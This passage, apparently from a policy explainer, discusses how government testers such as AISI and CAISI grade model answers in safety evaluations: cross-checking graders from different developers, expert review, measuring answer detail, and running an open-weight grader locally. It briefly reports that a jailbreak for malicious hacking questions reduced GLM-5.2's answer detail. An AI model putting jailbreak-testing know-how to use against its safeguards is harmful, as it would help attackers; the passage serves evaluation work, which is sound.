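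Graders are easier to replace. Testers could grade the same answers with models from two developers and have an expert read those the models grade differently. AISI already checks its grader against human experts. CAISI has measured how much relevant detail an answer contains, as well as whether a grader marks it as compliant. It found that the best jailbreak for malicious hacking questions usually made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, which counting refusals would not have shown.

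An open-weight model could be one of the graders. It might make some of the same mistakes as the closed models, especially if its developer trained it on their answers, so experts would still need to check a sample of its grades. But a government could run it on its own machine and keep it unchanged for years, and no company would see the answers it was grading.
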